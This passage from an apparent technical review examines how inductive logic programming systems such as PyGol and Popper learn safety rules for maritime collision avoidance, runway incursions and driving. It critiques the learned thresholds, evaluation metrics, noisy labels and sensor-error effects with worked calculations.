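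In *COLREG-Compliant Machine Learning for Safe and Legal Autonomous Maritime Navigation*, Treloar, Varghese and colleagues (2025) tested whether PyGol could recover the arc from a few examples. They divided the circle around a ship into 32 sectors of 11.25 degrees, with sector 0 centred on the bow, sector 8 on the starboard beam and sector 16 on the stern. The predicate `sector(Y,X,S)` is true when vessel X lies in sector S as seen from vessel Y. They also defined broader zones, such as `aft` for sectors 9 to 23. The predicate `risk_collision` has no definition yet, so they entered it by hand for each example.

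| Sector of the automated ship, seen from the other ship | Risk of collision | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | Yes | Overtaking |
| 12 | Yes | Overtaking |
| 23 | Yes | Not overtaking |
| 9 | Yes | Not overtaking |
| 12 | No | Not overtaking |

The bottom clause for the positive example in sector 12 contains everything the background knowledge implies about it. With the variables renamed and the conditions reordered, it reads:

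```
applies(Own,Other,rule13_overtaking) :-
    sector(Other,Own,12), quarter(Other,Own), broad(Other,Own),
    aft(Other,Own), starboard(Other,Own), risk_collision(Own,Other).
```

`Own` stands for the automated ship and `Other` for the other ship. The bottom clause for sector 22 also has `risk_collision` and `aft`, but it has `port` and `aft_beam` instead of `starboard`, `broad` and `quarter`. The zones alone are not enough for the task, because sectors 22 and 23 both lie in `port`, `aft` and `aft_beam`. PyGol therefore adds conditions that compare numbers, including `range(S,12,22)`, which is true if S is between 12 and 22.

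It then forms candidate clauses with three conditions each, 14 from the sector-22 example and 25 from the positive example in sector 12. Only three candidates appear in both lists:

| Conditions (besides having a sector) | Negative examples covered |
|---|---|
| Risk of collision, and aft | Sectors 9 and 23 |
| Aft, and sector 12 to 22 | Sector 12 without risk |
| Risk of collision, and sector 12 to 22 | None |

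PyGol selected the last one. With the same changes to names and order, it reads:

```
applies(Own,Other,rule13_overtaking) :-
    sector(Other,Own,S), range(S,12,22), risk_collision(Own,Other).
```

The published bottom clause for the sector-9 example gives its sector as 23, apparently by mistake, but either value leads to the same choice.

### The learned rule against the law

The hand-written version by Treloar and colleagues covers sectors 10 to 22, while the learned rule covers sectors 12 to 22. The learned limits are the sectors of the two positive examples. Treloar and colleagues describe the different starting point as an interpolation between the examples on either side of the boundary, but a value halfway between sectors 9 and 12 would be 10 or 11.

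*Satisfiability Modulo Theory Meets Inductive Logic Programming* (Upreti and Belle, 2025) explains that PyGol cannot invent a threshold, because every number in its rules has to come from the bottom clause of some example. The learned port limit matched the one in the hand-written rule because someone had placed a positive example in the last sector of the arc. If someone had done the same on the starboard side, that limit would presumably have matched too.

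The table compares the three versions for an automated ship that is closing on another with a risk of collision.

| Bearing from the other ship | Sector | Overtaking in law | Hand-written rule | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100° | 9 | No | No | No |
| 108° | 10 | No | Yes | No |
| 115° | 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 120° | 11 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 135° | 12 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 250° | 22 | No | Yes | Yes |

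The error at 120 degrees is dangerous. In law, the automated ship is overtaking and must keep clear, so the other ship will hold its course. If the learned clause replaced the hand-written one, the program would classify the encounter as a crossing. Because the other ship is to port, the program's duty clauses would then have the automated ship hold its course too. The learned rule begins at 129.375 degrees, so it misses the first eighth of the arc, or 16.875 degrees.

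The hand-written rule is also inexact, because sector 10 runs from 106.875 to 118.125 degrees and the legal limit falls exactly in its middle. A rule that starts at sector 10 wrongly treats a ship at 108 degrees as overtaking, while one that starts at sector 11 misses a ship at 115 degrees. Starting at sector 10 is the better choice, since the regulation treats doubtful cases as overtaking. More examples would never remove the error, because no set of whole sectors matches the legal arc. Removing it would require a finer division of the circle or a predicate that uses the bearing itself.

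Neither version can express an overtaking ship's duty to keep clear until it is past. As the ship draws level, it moves from sector 12 through sector 10 to sector 8, and both rules then stop applying, although the legal duty continues. Expressing that duty requires memory or a temporal operator such as "until", and it cannot be learned from five static examples.

The examples also contain a legal interpretation. Rule 13 does not mention a risk of collision, but the learned rule includes that condition because Treloar and colleagues labelled a ship in sector 12 without such a risk as not overtaking, in line with their hand-written version. They may be right that the distinction makes no practical difference, since a ship that poses no risk is already keeping clear. But a reviewer of the clause would need to know that the condition reflects a decision by the people who labelled the examples.

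Learning from so few examples worked as well as it did because the people choosing them already knew the answer. If the positive examples had instead come from recorded encounters, scattered at random across the 135-degree arc, and the learner had used their exact bearings, the example nearest each limit would lie on average 135/(n + 1) degrees inside it, where n is the number of examples. With two examples that gap is 45 degrees, and reducing it to one degree would take 134 examples.

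### An exception from case law

The other experiment in the marine study concerns an exception to Rule 15, the crossing rule, and is based on a collision between the *Thomaseverett* and the *Esso Chittagong*. The *Esso Chittagong* had the other ship on her starboard side and would ordinarily have had to give way, but she was in a narrow channel and constrained by her draught. According to Treloar and colleagues, the *Thomaseverett* held her course, and the court found that she had violated Rule 18, which gives some vessels special status.

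PyGol received three examples. In two, the automated ship was constrained by its draught and another ship was approaching from starboard, in sector 4 or sector 2. Both were positive. The negative example had a ship in sector 4 and no constraint. PyGol returned this clause, again shown with renamed variables and reordered conditions:

```
priority(Own,Other,rule16_giveway,rule17_standon,rule16_standon) :-
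    applies(Own,Other,rule18_privilege),
    applies(Own,Other,rule15_crossing),
    starboard(Own,Other).
```

In words, if the other ship is to starboard in a crossing and the automated ship is privileged under Rule 18, its duty to stand on overrides its duty to give way. This is the exception that Treloar and colleagues wanted. But the sector-4 examples differ only in the draught constraint, so they leave little to discover. The privilege condition alone would separate all three examples, so they don't test whether the exception should be limited to crossings or to ships on the starboard side.

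The clause also contains a naming error. Its last argument should name the rule to follow, but it is `rule16_standon`, which does not exist in the background knowledge. Rule 16 there is the duty to give way, and Rule 17 is the duty to stand on. PyGol copied the name from the training examples. A program that looked up the duty by that name would find nothing.

A disputed reading of the law can enter a rule the same way. A lawyer who thinks Rule 8(f) preserves the constrained ship's duty to give way would label both positive examples as negative, leaving no exception to learn.

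### Wrong labels and rare hazards

The formal definition assumes that every label is correct. Suppose someone adds a sixth overtaking example by mislabeling a ship in sector 5 that poses a risk of collision. A learner that has to fit every example could not widen the range to 5–22, because that would cover the negative example in sector 9. It would instead add a second clause for the mislabeled example, and the automated ship would misclassify some crossings.

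Cropper and Morel list Aleph, a classical ILP system descended from Progol, as able to handle such errors. *Learning Explanatory Rules from Noisy Data* (2017) was therefore too sweeping in calling the inability to handle them the main disadvantage of traditional ILP. The first version of Cropper and Morel's own system, Popper, could not handle them, but later versions can. This matters for incident reports, which are full of errors and which Wang and colleagues fed to Popper.

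A common remedy is to choose the hypothesis with the minimum description length, which weighs a hypothesis's size against its mistakes. In a simple version, the description length is the number of literals, counting heads and conditions, plus the number of examples the hypothesis gets wrong. The learned overtaking clause has a head and three conditions, so its description length on the original five examples is 4. Returning no rule gives a description length of only 2, because it misses the two positive examples. Adding a four-literal clause therefore reduces the description length only if the clause covers more than four positive examples.

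Tolerating noise conflicts with learning from a handful of examples. This is also a safety problem, because a real hazard recorded only three times looks like three mistakes. An engineer can penalise missed hazards more heavily, but this also gives more influence to examples mislabelled as hazards. *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length* (2025) instead gives hypotheses prior probabilities. This method handled noisy data about as well as an existing description-length method, and a prior preference for more general rules helped it learn from less data.

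### Finding numerical thresholds

Some systems can work out numbers that do not occur in any example. Upreti and Belle combined PyGol with Z3, a solver for logical formulas that contain arithmetic. PyGol proposes a clause with blanks in place of the numbers, such as "x is between ? and ?". Z3 then fills the blanks so that the clause covers all the positive examples and as few negative ones as possible.

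They compared this combination with NumSynth, an ILP system built for numerical rules, on six artificial tasks such as finding the line that separates two groups of points. NumSynth was 100% accurate on four tasks and ran out of time on two. PyGol with Z3 completed all six, but its accuracy ranged from 78% to 94%. An engineer could use a threshold learned this way as a first draft, but it would be too inaccurate for a hard rule.

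A solver also cannot supply information that the examples lack. If the marine examples had given exact bearings at the centres of their sectors, the nearest negative and positive examples on the starboard side would have been at 101.25 and 135 degrees, and any limit between them would have fitted the data equally well. When a statute gives the limit, as Rule 13 does, it makes more sense to write that limit in by hand and have the program learn only what the law does not specify.

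### How far the search scales

The number of variables in a clause has a large effect on search time. In one task from Cropper and colleagues' symmetry-breaking paper, Popper searched for a rule that distinguishes eastbound from westbound trains. It spent an average of 125 seconds generating hypotheses with up to seven variables and 1,411 seconds with up to eight. With up to nine, it reached the one-hour limit. Much of that time went on clauses that differ only in the names of their variables. Skipping most of these duplicates cut the times to 4, 7 and 17 seconds. Across 449 tasks, however, the change significantly reduced the time on only 97 and made no significant difference on nearly all the others.

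Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna (2025) show in *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)* how quickly the number of possible hypotheses grows. With three properties, five two-place relations and four variables, there are 3 × 4 + 5 × 16 = 92 possible conditions. Choosing four of them, with repeats allowed, gives 3,183,545 clauses, and a hypothesis can be any set of these clauses. Before learning, their program uses the background knowledge to find combinations of conditions that cannot be useful. In the marine vocabulary, for example, it could discard any clause that places a ship both to port and to starboard, or that adds `aft` to `quarter`, since `quarter` already implies `aft`. In the best case, ten seconds of this preprocessing cut learning time from more than ten hours to two seconds.

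Templates for the form of a clause can also speed up the search. In *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (2025), a method with templates usually finished within 10 seconds, while ILASP, a system without them, could not complete its search in five minutes. But to use templates, the engineer has to guess the form of the rule in advance.

The runway and overtaking clauses each have only three variables, so search time does not limit rules of this size. It could become a problem for rules about sequences of events, which may need a variable for each moment as well as each vehicle.

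Benterki and colleagues replaced Popper's generator with a language model, while a conventional program still tested each hypothesis. They compared the two systems on 30 standard tasks without noise. Popper solved all 30 in an average of 82 seconds, although one took 1,186. The new system also solved all 30 with each of three language models. It needed fewer than two rounds on average but took longer, averaging 334 to 1,632 seconds depending on the model. When the researchers replaced meaningful predicate names with labels such as `p1`, the system needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as many rounds but still solved every task, so the models were not relying on the names alone.

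A language model does not necessarily stay within the declared vocabulary. In nine of ten programming tasks, GPT 5.4 Pro used an undeclared notation for lists. An engineer who relies on the declarations to limit what a rule can contain would have to check the output separately.

One of the 30 tasks, about how pointers behave in computer programs, had no negative examples. Popper returned rules that fitted coincidences in the background knowledge and would fail on larger programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the textbook solution. GPT 5.4 Pro also had a correct rule, but then shortened it into a wrong one that still passed every test.

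## Inducing rules from incident reports and recorded trajectories

The overtaking rule came from five examples that people had chosen and labelled. Wang and colleagues started from 300 written reports of aviation accidents and incidents, and from recordings of ordinary airport traffic. Neither source contains predicates, so other models had to extract them before Popper could learn rules, and those models make mistakes.

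### From accident reports to collision rules

Experts fix the list of predicates in advance and set limits on the search, such as the maximum length of a clause. Pretrained models write the other inputs that Popper needs, including the file that defines the hypothesis space. The process has two extraction steps and four checks:

1. **Reports.** A program adds airport data to each report, such as runway numbers and directions. A language model then picks out the aircraft, vehicles and runways and states the relations between them as predicates. The reports supply the positive examples.
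2. **Routine traffic.** A program draws recorded aircraft tracks on an image of the airport, on which people have labelled the runways. A vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, states what it sees with the same predicates. These scenes supply the negative examples.
3. **Format check.** A program tests each extraction for correct syntax and consistent content. After three failed attempts, it discards the report or scene.
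4. **Pair check.** The program pairs one report with one routine scene and runs Popper on the pair. If Popper finds no rule that separates the two, the program discards the pair.
5. **Merging check.** The program adds the surviving pairs one at a time, in the order of the reports' dates, and Popper learns a new rule set after each addition. A pair stays only if some rule set classifies every example so far correctly. Otherwise the program removes examples from the new pair until the rest fit, or discards the whole pair. If it loses too many pairs this way, it starts again in a random order.
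6. **Support check.** The program counts the positive examples that each rule covers. It deletes any rule that covers fewer than 20% as many as the rule with the widest coverage.

The pair check is easy to pass. Suppose a report describes an aircraft crossing a runway while another lands on it, and the routine scene contains no crossings. A rule that any crossing aircraft may collide with any landing aircraft distinguishes the report from the routine scene. The rule fails during merging if another routine scene shows an aircraft crossing one runway while another lands on a parallel runway. Popper then has to find a narrower rule that requires both aircraft to be on the same runway.

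The final set has 15 rules. With its variables renamed and its conditions reordered, one of them reads:

```
collision(Waiting,Landing) :-
    holding_on_runway(Waiting,R1), same_runway(R1,R2), landing_runway(Landing,R2).
```

Two aircraft may collide if one is landing on a runway while the other is waiting on it. At Haneda, an airliner landed on a runway where a coast guard aircraft was standing, and the two collided.

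The condition `same_runway` is needed because a runway has a different number at each end. At JFK, for example, 13R and 31L are the same runway. The condition lets the rule work when the landing is recorded under one number and the waiting aircraft under the other. A reviewer can see by comparing two lines of text that the runway clause for crossing aircraft, in the same set, lacks this condition. That clause would miss an aircraft crossing "13R" while another lands on "31L", unless the grounding step gives each runway a single name or another rule covers the case.

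### Results on 88 test cases

The 38 test scenarios contained 44 incursions and 44 harmless cases. Wang and colleagues took 28 of the scenarios from publicly documented serious incursions at various airports and constructed the other ten to cover common patterns. People wrote the predicates for the test by hand, so the results show how well the rules work when the predicates are correct.

The main measure was F1, which combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R). The counts in the table follow from the published percentages, and the last row is a calculation for comparison.

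| Source of the rules | F1 | Incursions found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, writing rules from 300 reports | 70.4% | Several splits fit | Several splits fit |
| One run of Popper on all the extracted data | 50.8% | 15 of 44 | 0 of 44 |
| Full process, 10 reports | 52.5% | 16 of 44 | 1 of 44 |
| Full process, 300 reports | 94.0% | 39 of 44 | 0 of 44 |
| An alarm in every case | 66.7% | 44 of 44 | 44 of 44 |

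F1 does not count harmless cases in which a program correctly raises no alarm. A program that always raises an alarm would therefore score higher than the single run of Popper and close to GPT-4o. GPT-4o's score could mean finding 25 of the 44 incursions with two false alarms, or all 44 with 37 false alarms. An assurance engineer would treat those two systems very differently, so recall and the false-alarm rate are more useful than F1.

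The comparison with GPT-4o also provides little evidence about the value of ILP. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, it was given only the reports and not the routine traffic, and no solver checked its rules. The single run of Popper is a fairer comparison because it used the same predicates and search limits. Checking and merging the data in stages raised the number of incursions found from 15 to 39. Adding reports helped about as much, raising recall from 36.4% with 10 reports to 88.6% with 300.

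With five of 44 incursions missed, the exact binomial 95% confidence interval for recall is 75% to 96%. The corresponding interval for the false-alarm rate is zero to 8%. Both intervals assume independent cases, but some cases share a scenario, so the real uncertainty is greater.

The perfect precision depends on the equal numbers of incursions and harmless cases. If the true false-alarm rate were 1%, the rules would still have a 64% chance of raising no alarms in 44 harmless cases. But at an airport with 10,000 harmless situations for every incursion, they would raise about 100 false alarms for each real one, and precision would be below 1%. To rule this out, an engineer would have to run the rules on months of routine traffic, which is much easier to get than accident reports.

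The hand-written rule set that Wang and colleagues built to check their annotations helps explain the five misses, though it is not a fair baseline. It classified every case correctly using the same predicates, so missing predicates did not cause the misses. Either the 300 reports contained too few incursions of those kinds, the checks discarded the rules that covered them, or the search limits excluded the necessary clauses. Running the rules from before the support check on the same test would show how many of the misses that final check caused.

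### How the checks can discard real accidents

Wang and colleagues prove that, before the support check, the rule set covers every accepted positive example and no accepted negative one. The proof is short because the program accepts examples only on that condition. It therefore does not apply to new incursions or to reports that the program rejected. The guarantee for positive examples also lapses after the support check, because deleting rules can leave an accident uncovered, although it cannot create a false alarm.

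The program can discard a true report because the vocabulary is too small. For example, if a pilot lines up to land on a taxiway by mistake, no predicate describes the error, since `landing_runway` requires a runway. If Popper then finds no rule for the pair, the program discards the report as unreliable.

A true report can also conflict with a routine scene. Controllers often let an aircraft cross a runway behind one that has landed and rolled past the crossing point. The predicates contain no positions or times, so this can look identical to crossing in front of a landing aircraft. If such a routine scene enters the merged data first, the program will reject later reports of dangerous crossings, because no rule can fit both. The program treats data it has already accepted as more reliable than new data, but here both would be accurate, and rejecting the reports would prevent it from learning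 a rule against dangerous crossings.

The support check can also delete rules for rare accidents. Suppose the most common pattern accounts for 60 reports and a rare one for 12. The threshold is 20% of 60, or 12, so the rare rule just meets it. If the next year adds ten reports of the common pattern and none of the rare one, the threshold rises to 14 and the program deletes the rare rule, although the hazard has not changed. Wang and colleagues found that the final number of rules sometimes fell as they added reports, and they traced this to the support check.

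An engineer who uses this process should read every discarded report and deleted rule, because the process removes the most unusual accidents along with extraction errors.

### What a filter with the learned rules would leave unguarded

Suppose an engineer puts the 15 rules into an action filter that blocks unsafe taxi commands. If real incursions resemble those in the test, the filter would let through about one in nine, and the confidence interval extends to one in four. The rules also have gaps, visible in their form, that the test does not measure.

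The three rules that Wang and colleagues print all involve a landing aircraft. In the 2023 incident at JFK, the other aircraft was taking off, so none of the three would have blocked the crossing. One of the other twelve rules may cover this case, since the vocabulary includes `takeoff_runway`. A learner could avoid separate rules for landings and take-offs by working in stages. In *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, the program learns an ordered list of concepts and adds each one to its background knowledge. An airport version could first learn when a runway is in use, then learn a single rule against crossing it during that time.

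The clause also leaves out timing, because `landing_runway` can only be true or false. If a crossing takes 30 seconds, an aircraft approaching at 70 m/s covers 2.1 km in that time, so the grounding step has to make `landing_runway` true while the aircraft is still more than 2.1 km away. If it does so only at touchdown, the filter will allow the crossing. The clause doesn't specify which definition is used.

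Blocking a command may not remove the danger either. The natural substitute for a blocked taxi command is to stay put, but for an aircraft already on the runway, that is the hazard that the rule about waiting aircraft describes. The filter would need a fallback that gets the aircraft off the runway, and the learned rules do not contain one. They also do not specify which aircraft must act. The predicate `collision` only describes a danger, and either the landing aircraft could go around or the other could keep clear, so someone has to assign that duty in a hand-written rule.

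These predicates cannot express some hazards. For example, `on_taxiway` takes an aircraft but no taxiway as an argument, so no rule built from these predicates could distinguish two aircraft meeting head-on on one taxiway from two at opposite ends of the airport. The rules were meant for runways, so the study did not need this distinction, but a filter for all ground movements would need more predicates.

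### Four ways to learn from trajectories

Accident reports record failures, but most road data record vehicles that arrived safely. Researchers have tried several ways to learn rules from these data or test rules on them. *Symbolic Imitation Learning* (2025), the only ILP method of the four described here, uses Popper to learn rules for motorway driving. Xiong and colleagues learn temporal-logic rules that score candidate paths. *DRIVE* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) learns a numerical limit on how a vehicle may move. *Synthesizing Trajectory Queries from Examples* (Mell, Bastani and colleagues, 2023) learns queries that find a given pattern of movement in video.

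| Source | Examples | Form of the rule | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Symbolic Imitation Learning* | Invented motorway scenes with human labels | Ten rules about nearby vehicles | 96–100% of simulated runs without a collision |
| Xiong and colleagues | Over 100 hours of recorded driving, all treated as correct | Conditions and required actions in temporal logic | Planning score of 0.92–0.93, against 0.79–0.81 for a neural scorer |
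| Geng and colleagues | Recorded urban driving, all treated as correct | A learned cost for each movement, with an upper limit | At most 0.08% of steps over the learned limit |
| Mell and colleagues | 12 labelled trajectories per task, then 25 more | Predicates in sequence, with learned thresholds | F1 above 0.9 on 15 of 17 tasks |

### Lane-change rules from labelled scenes

*Symbolic Imitation Learning* uses traffic scenes described by people rather than recordings of drivers, despite its name. For each scene, people labelled the car's possible actions, for instance as fatal or not. The predicates divide the car's surroundings into eight sectors and represent whether each sector contains a vehicle, whether that vehicle is faster or slower by more than 5 km/h, and whether there is a lane to move into.

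Popper learned each rule in a fraction of a second. Under these rules, moving right is fatal if the sector to the right contains a vehicle or lies off the road. It is risky if a faster vehicle is behind on the right or a slower one is ahead on the right. A hand-written ranking combines the rules so that the car never takes a fatal action, takes a risky one only if no others remain, and otherwise chooses the most efficient action.

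The tests put a simulated car among recorded vehicles on a 2.1 km stretch of road. On the first dataset, the car had no collisions in one direction of travel, and 98% of runs in the other direction were free of collisions. On a second dataset, from which the researchers had removed some vehicles to make room, 96% of runs were free of collisions. The recorded vehicles could not react to the car, so some hit it from behind.

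Three neural networks that imitated drivers collided more often than the system using Popper's rules. But the networks learned from recorded actions, while Popper had labels that marked fatal actions, so the comparison measures the value of those labels as much as that of inductive logic programming. The learned rules repeat what the labellers already knew, and no independent expert checked them. An engineer could have written the rule about moving right in less time than it took to prepare the scenes used to learn it.

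None of the ten rules includes a speed limit. The car averaged 116 km/h, although its target speed was 110. One likely reason is that the rule for following has the car match the speed of the vehicle ahead, however fast it is going.

The researchers also flipped some of the labels at random and concluded that the method is brittle. Their figures are also consistent with the method still finding good rules, because scoring against flipped labels lowers the measured performance of even a correct rule. Suppose there are 100 risky scenes and 1,000 harmless ones, and 10% of the labels in each group are flipped. Ten risky scenes are then labelled "harmless", and 100 harmless ones are labelled "risky". The correct rule still picks out the original 100 risky scenes, of which 90 are labelled "risky", so its measured precision is 90%. Since 190 scenes now have that label, its measured recall is 90/190,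 or 47%.

The table compares this calculation with the published results for risky moves to the right.

| Labels flipped | Precision, published | Precision, correct rule | Recall, published | Recall, correct rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 99% | 98% | 82% | 83% |
| 5% | 97% | 95% | 64% | 66% |
| 10% | 90% | 90% | 46% | 47% |
| 20% | 78% | 80% | 27% | 29% |

The ratio of ten harmless scenes to each risky one is an assumption, but the same ratio fits all four rows. With other ratios, the same calculation fits most of the other rules. Popper may therefore have kept finding the correct rule while the researchers scored it against the wrong labels. Scoring the learned rules against the original labels would show whether this happened.

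Differences in how drivers behave are a bigger obstacle to inducing rules than label noise. *Symbolic Imitation Learning* notes that people often act differently in similar situations for reasons that no sensor records, which makes it hard to extract consistent rules from real driving.

### Learning when every example is correct

Without negative examples, a trivial rule that permits everything fits the data perfectly. Xiong and colleagues use two pressures during training to prevent this. One tightens each threshold in small steps, for instance by raising the required gap from one metre towards two. The other favours joining conditions with "and" instead of "or". In ten runs on car-following scenes, their chosen settings produced no trivial rules. When they made either pressure ten times weaker, 40% to 50% of the rules were trivial.

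These pressures take the place of the missing negative examples, so they help to decide what the rule is. Suppose the program has two fragments, "it is dry, or the car slows down" and "the road is wide, or the car slows down". Joining them with "and" requires the car to slow down if the road is wet or narrow, while joining them with "or" requires it only if the road is both. A preference for "and" therefore pushes towards the stricter rule whatever the drivers did. The published proof that the method can express joint conditions does not account for this difference. It joins the fragments with "and" but treats the result as if the car had to slow down only when both conditions held.

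The learned numbers can also vary between training runs. Over five runs, the comfort limit for acceleration to the right averaged 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.51. Xiong and colleagues attribute such variation to differences between driving environments, such as Boston's narrow streets and the wide boulevards of Las Vegas. If so, a single limit for all cities may not suit any of them. An engineer should look at several runs before putting such a number in a rule.

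The planning scores are also somewhat optimistic because the rules scored paths using the recorded movements of other vehicles over the next four seconds, which a car on the road would have to predict.

Geng and colleagues face the same problem of missing negative examples with a different kind of rule. A neural network assigns each movement from one state s to the next state s′ a cost φ, which is never negative. The lower the cost, the more probable the movement:

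```
p(s′ | s) = exp(−φ(s, s′)) / Z
```

Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Training adjusts the costs to make the recorded movements as probable as possible, and the planner then tries to keep every movement's cost at or below 0.05. The published training objective treats Z as a constant. Taken literally, it gives the best score to a network that assigns zero cost to every movement, which is again a rule that permits everything. To prevent this, Z has to change with the costs, so that making one movement more probable makes others less probable.

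The main result, a violation rate of 0.0%, is weak evidence that the learned limit is a good one. Geng and colleagues measured violations against the same limit that the planner was enforcing, so a limit that allowed everything would also have produced no violations. One of the baselines, a simple search method, had no violations either. The results for a fixed requirement to stay at least 10 metres from the vehicle ahead are more informative. The planner was supposed to treat this requirement as a hard constraint, but broke it in 3.3% of steps on a second urban recording, 4.7% at roundabouts and 4.6% on a motorway.

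The learned cost is also difficult to audit because it comes from a network with 23 inputs and three hidden layers, which has no clauses that a reviewer can read or correct.

### Habits that turn into rules

A method that treats all recorded driving as correct learns what is common. If most drivers follow too closely, the method gives close following a low cost, and a planner that stays within the learned limit will also follow too closely. The rule that excuses speeding while overtaking arose this way. The opposite error, giving a high cost to a correct but rare action, is just as serious. An emergency swerve is rare in ordinary recordings, so it may get a high cost, and a strict limit could then forbid a swerve that would prevent a collision.

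Rules learned from recorded driving can accept drivers' bad habits and forbid good manoeuvres, and more recordings of the same drivers won't correct either error. To look for bad habits, an engineer can check the same candidate paths against the learned rules and a formalised traffic law, then examine each path that the learned rules accept but the law forbids. To find good manoeuvres that the learned rules forbid, the engineer needs examples of emergencies from test tracks or simulation.

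Readable rules make this comparison more useful. If a reviewer sees that a learned rule allows speeding only while overtaking, they can delete that exception and keep the speed limit. With a learned cost function, the reviewer can only add a separate rule or retrain the network on different data.

### Queries that find a pattern in recordings

The method of Mell and colleagues avoids learning habits as norms because a person decides which trajectories are examples of the pattern. An engineer who has seen one risky manoeuvre can use the method to find similar ones in hours of traffic video. The system starts with two positive and ten negative examples and searches for queries that fit them. These queries are built from predicates such as "in lane 1" or "speed at least θ", where θ is an unknown threshold.

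The paper gives a small example of how the thresholds follow from the data, using the query "speed at least a, then speed at least b". The positive example has speeds of 0.5 and then 0.8, and the negative example has 0.9 and then 0.6.

- To match the positive example, a must be at most 0.5 and b at most 0.8.
- The negative example matches whenever a is at most 0.9 and b is at most 0.6.
- To accept the first and reject the second, a must be at most 0.5 and b must lie above 0.6 and no higher than 0.8.

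Each example thus rules out a region of values. The system takes a value from the middle of the region that remains, here 0.7 for b. PyGol, by contrast, put the limits of the overtaking arc exactly on its positive examples.

Many queries usually fit the first 12 examples, so the system asks the user to label the trajectory on which their results differ most. It then discards the queries that misclassified that trajectory and repeats the process. On a task about one car driving close to another in a parallel lane, F1 rose from 0.07 to 0.92 after ten labels and to 1.00 after 25. With randomly chosen trajectories, F1 reached only 0.12.

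An assurance engineer could use such a query as an offline monitor or to collect examples for a rule learner. The tests show only that the system can recover patterns someone has already defined. For the traffic videos, the labels came from queries the researchers wrote by hand. A person labelling by eye would be less consistent, which matters because the system discards every query that disagrees with even one label.

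The worst result was on a pattern that matters for safety, a car turning into a lane that another car is using. F1 fell from 0.60 to 0.18 over 25 labels, while choosing trajectories at random raised it to 0.78. The search allowed at most three predicates, and the original query for this pattern has four. On other tasks a shorter query often did almost as well as the original, but here it did not, and the extra labels could not make up for the missing predicate.

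## Testing the rules under sensor error and in new conditions

A correct rule still fails if its predicates are wrong. The learned runway rules found 39 of 44 incursions using predicates that people had written. In service, detectors and trackers would supply the predicates, and their errors would reduce the number of incursions found.

### How detection errors combine

One of the learned runway rules raises an alarm if an aircraft is waiting on a runway, another is landing, and both are using the same runway. Suppose the software recognises each condition 98% of the time when it is true. If the errors are independent, the rule raises an alarm for 94.1% of real hazards (0.98³) and misses about one in 17. A rule with ten such conditions would miss almost one in five. For a three-condition rule to catch 99.9% of hazards, the software would have to recognise each condition 99.97% of the time.

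These misses add to any caused by gaps in the rules. If each catch by the runway rules depended on three such detections, the rules' recall would fall from 88.6% to about 83%.

Detectors often fail together, for instance in fog. This hardly affects the average performance of a single rule. If the three errors always coincided, the rule would catch 98% of hazards, and no pattern of errors could bring it below 94%. But correlated errors concentrate the misses in bad conditions, as in this invented example:

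| Weather | Share of hazards | Each condition recognised | Rule raises an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 99.5% | 98.5% |
| Fog | 10% | 84.5% | 60.3% |
| Overall | 100% | 98.0% | 94.7% |

The overall figure is slightly better than with independent errors, but the rule misses two in five hazards in fog. Correlated errors also make backups less useful. If a second set of detectors is equally weak in fog, both sets will miss the same 1.6% of hazards, whereas multiplying their average miss rates gives only 0.3%. Engineers should therefore measure detection separately for each kind of weather, light and location.

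Errors in exceptions have the opposite effect. The following-distance rule excuses a short gap just after another car cuts in. If the system misses a cut-in, the rule raises a false alarm, but if it reports a cut-in that never happened, the rule lets the car follow too closely. For each predicate, the engineer has to work out whether a missed detection or a false one is more dangerous.

Chen, Vergari and Zhao (2026), in *Can VLMs Reason Robustly?*, tested this chain. They compiled known rules into a logic circuit, which applies them exactly, and used a vision-language model to supply the predicates. The circuit was always right when the predicates were correct, and its accuracy fell as they flipped more predicates at random. On SDD-OIA, a driving dataset with 21 labelled predicates, the fine-tuned vision model scored 37.3%, which is apparently the share of images where it got every predicate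 right. It scored 31.9% on images with unfamiliar combinations of permitted actions. For comparison, 21 independent detectors that were each right 95% of the time would all be right on about 34% of images. The vision models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a larger one might do better.

Explicit rules helped when conditions changed. When models trained to add three-digit numbers were tested on seven-digit numbers, the end-to-end model's accuracy fell from 92.7% to 13.5%, while the accuracy of the version with a circuit fell only from 85.9% to 78.7%. The circuit helped less when the objects were unfamiliar, because exact reasoning can't make up for a shape that the vision model fails to recognise. On a task about coloured shapes, new shapes reduced the circuit version's accuracy from 100% to 80.6%, compared with 72.9% for the end-to-end model.

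### Correct actions from wrong symbols

Training can also give a predicate a systematically wrong meaning. A network that lowers P(red) to escape a penalty may run a red light, but some reasoning shortcuts leave every action in the training data correct. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. The training data label the correct action for each image but not the predicates, so the network can learn to report "red light" whenever there is either. If the same network is then used in an ambulance, which may pass red lights in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians, the ambulance could mistake a pedestrian for a red light and fail to stop.

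| Actual scene | Network reports | Car's action | Ambulance's action in an emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Goes | Goes |
| Red light | Red light | Stops | Goes |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stops | Goes, wrongly |
| Both | Red light | Stops | Goes, wrongly |

No test of the car's actions would have revealed the error.

The main formal result counts the shortcuts a task allows. Let g be the true values of the predicates in a scene, α(g) the values the network reports, and β the rule that turns predicates into an action. A mapping α fits the training data if

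```
β(α(g)) = β(g)    for every combination g in the training data
```

The number of shortcuts is the number of mappings that fit, minus one for the correct mapping. In the car example, only "neither" leads to "go", so the network must report it correctly. The other three combinations all lead to "stop", so the network can report each of them as any of the three. That gives 3³ = 27 mappings, of which 26 are shortcuts. If we add a predicate for green lights and let the car go only if the light is green and nothing requires it to stop, seven combinations lead to "stop", and there are 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542 shortcuts.

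If the count is zero, any network that fits the actions perfectly also gets the predicates right. This theorem assumes that each scene determines its predicates, that the predicates determine the action, and that the network cannot improve its fit by spreading probability over combinations of predicates that lead to different actions. When several combinations lead to the same action, a sufficiently flexible network can get every action right while its predicates are arbitrarily wrong, and more data of the same kind will not prevent this.

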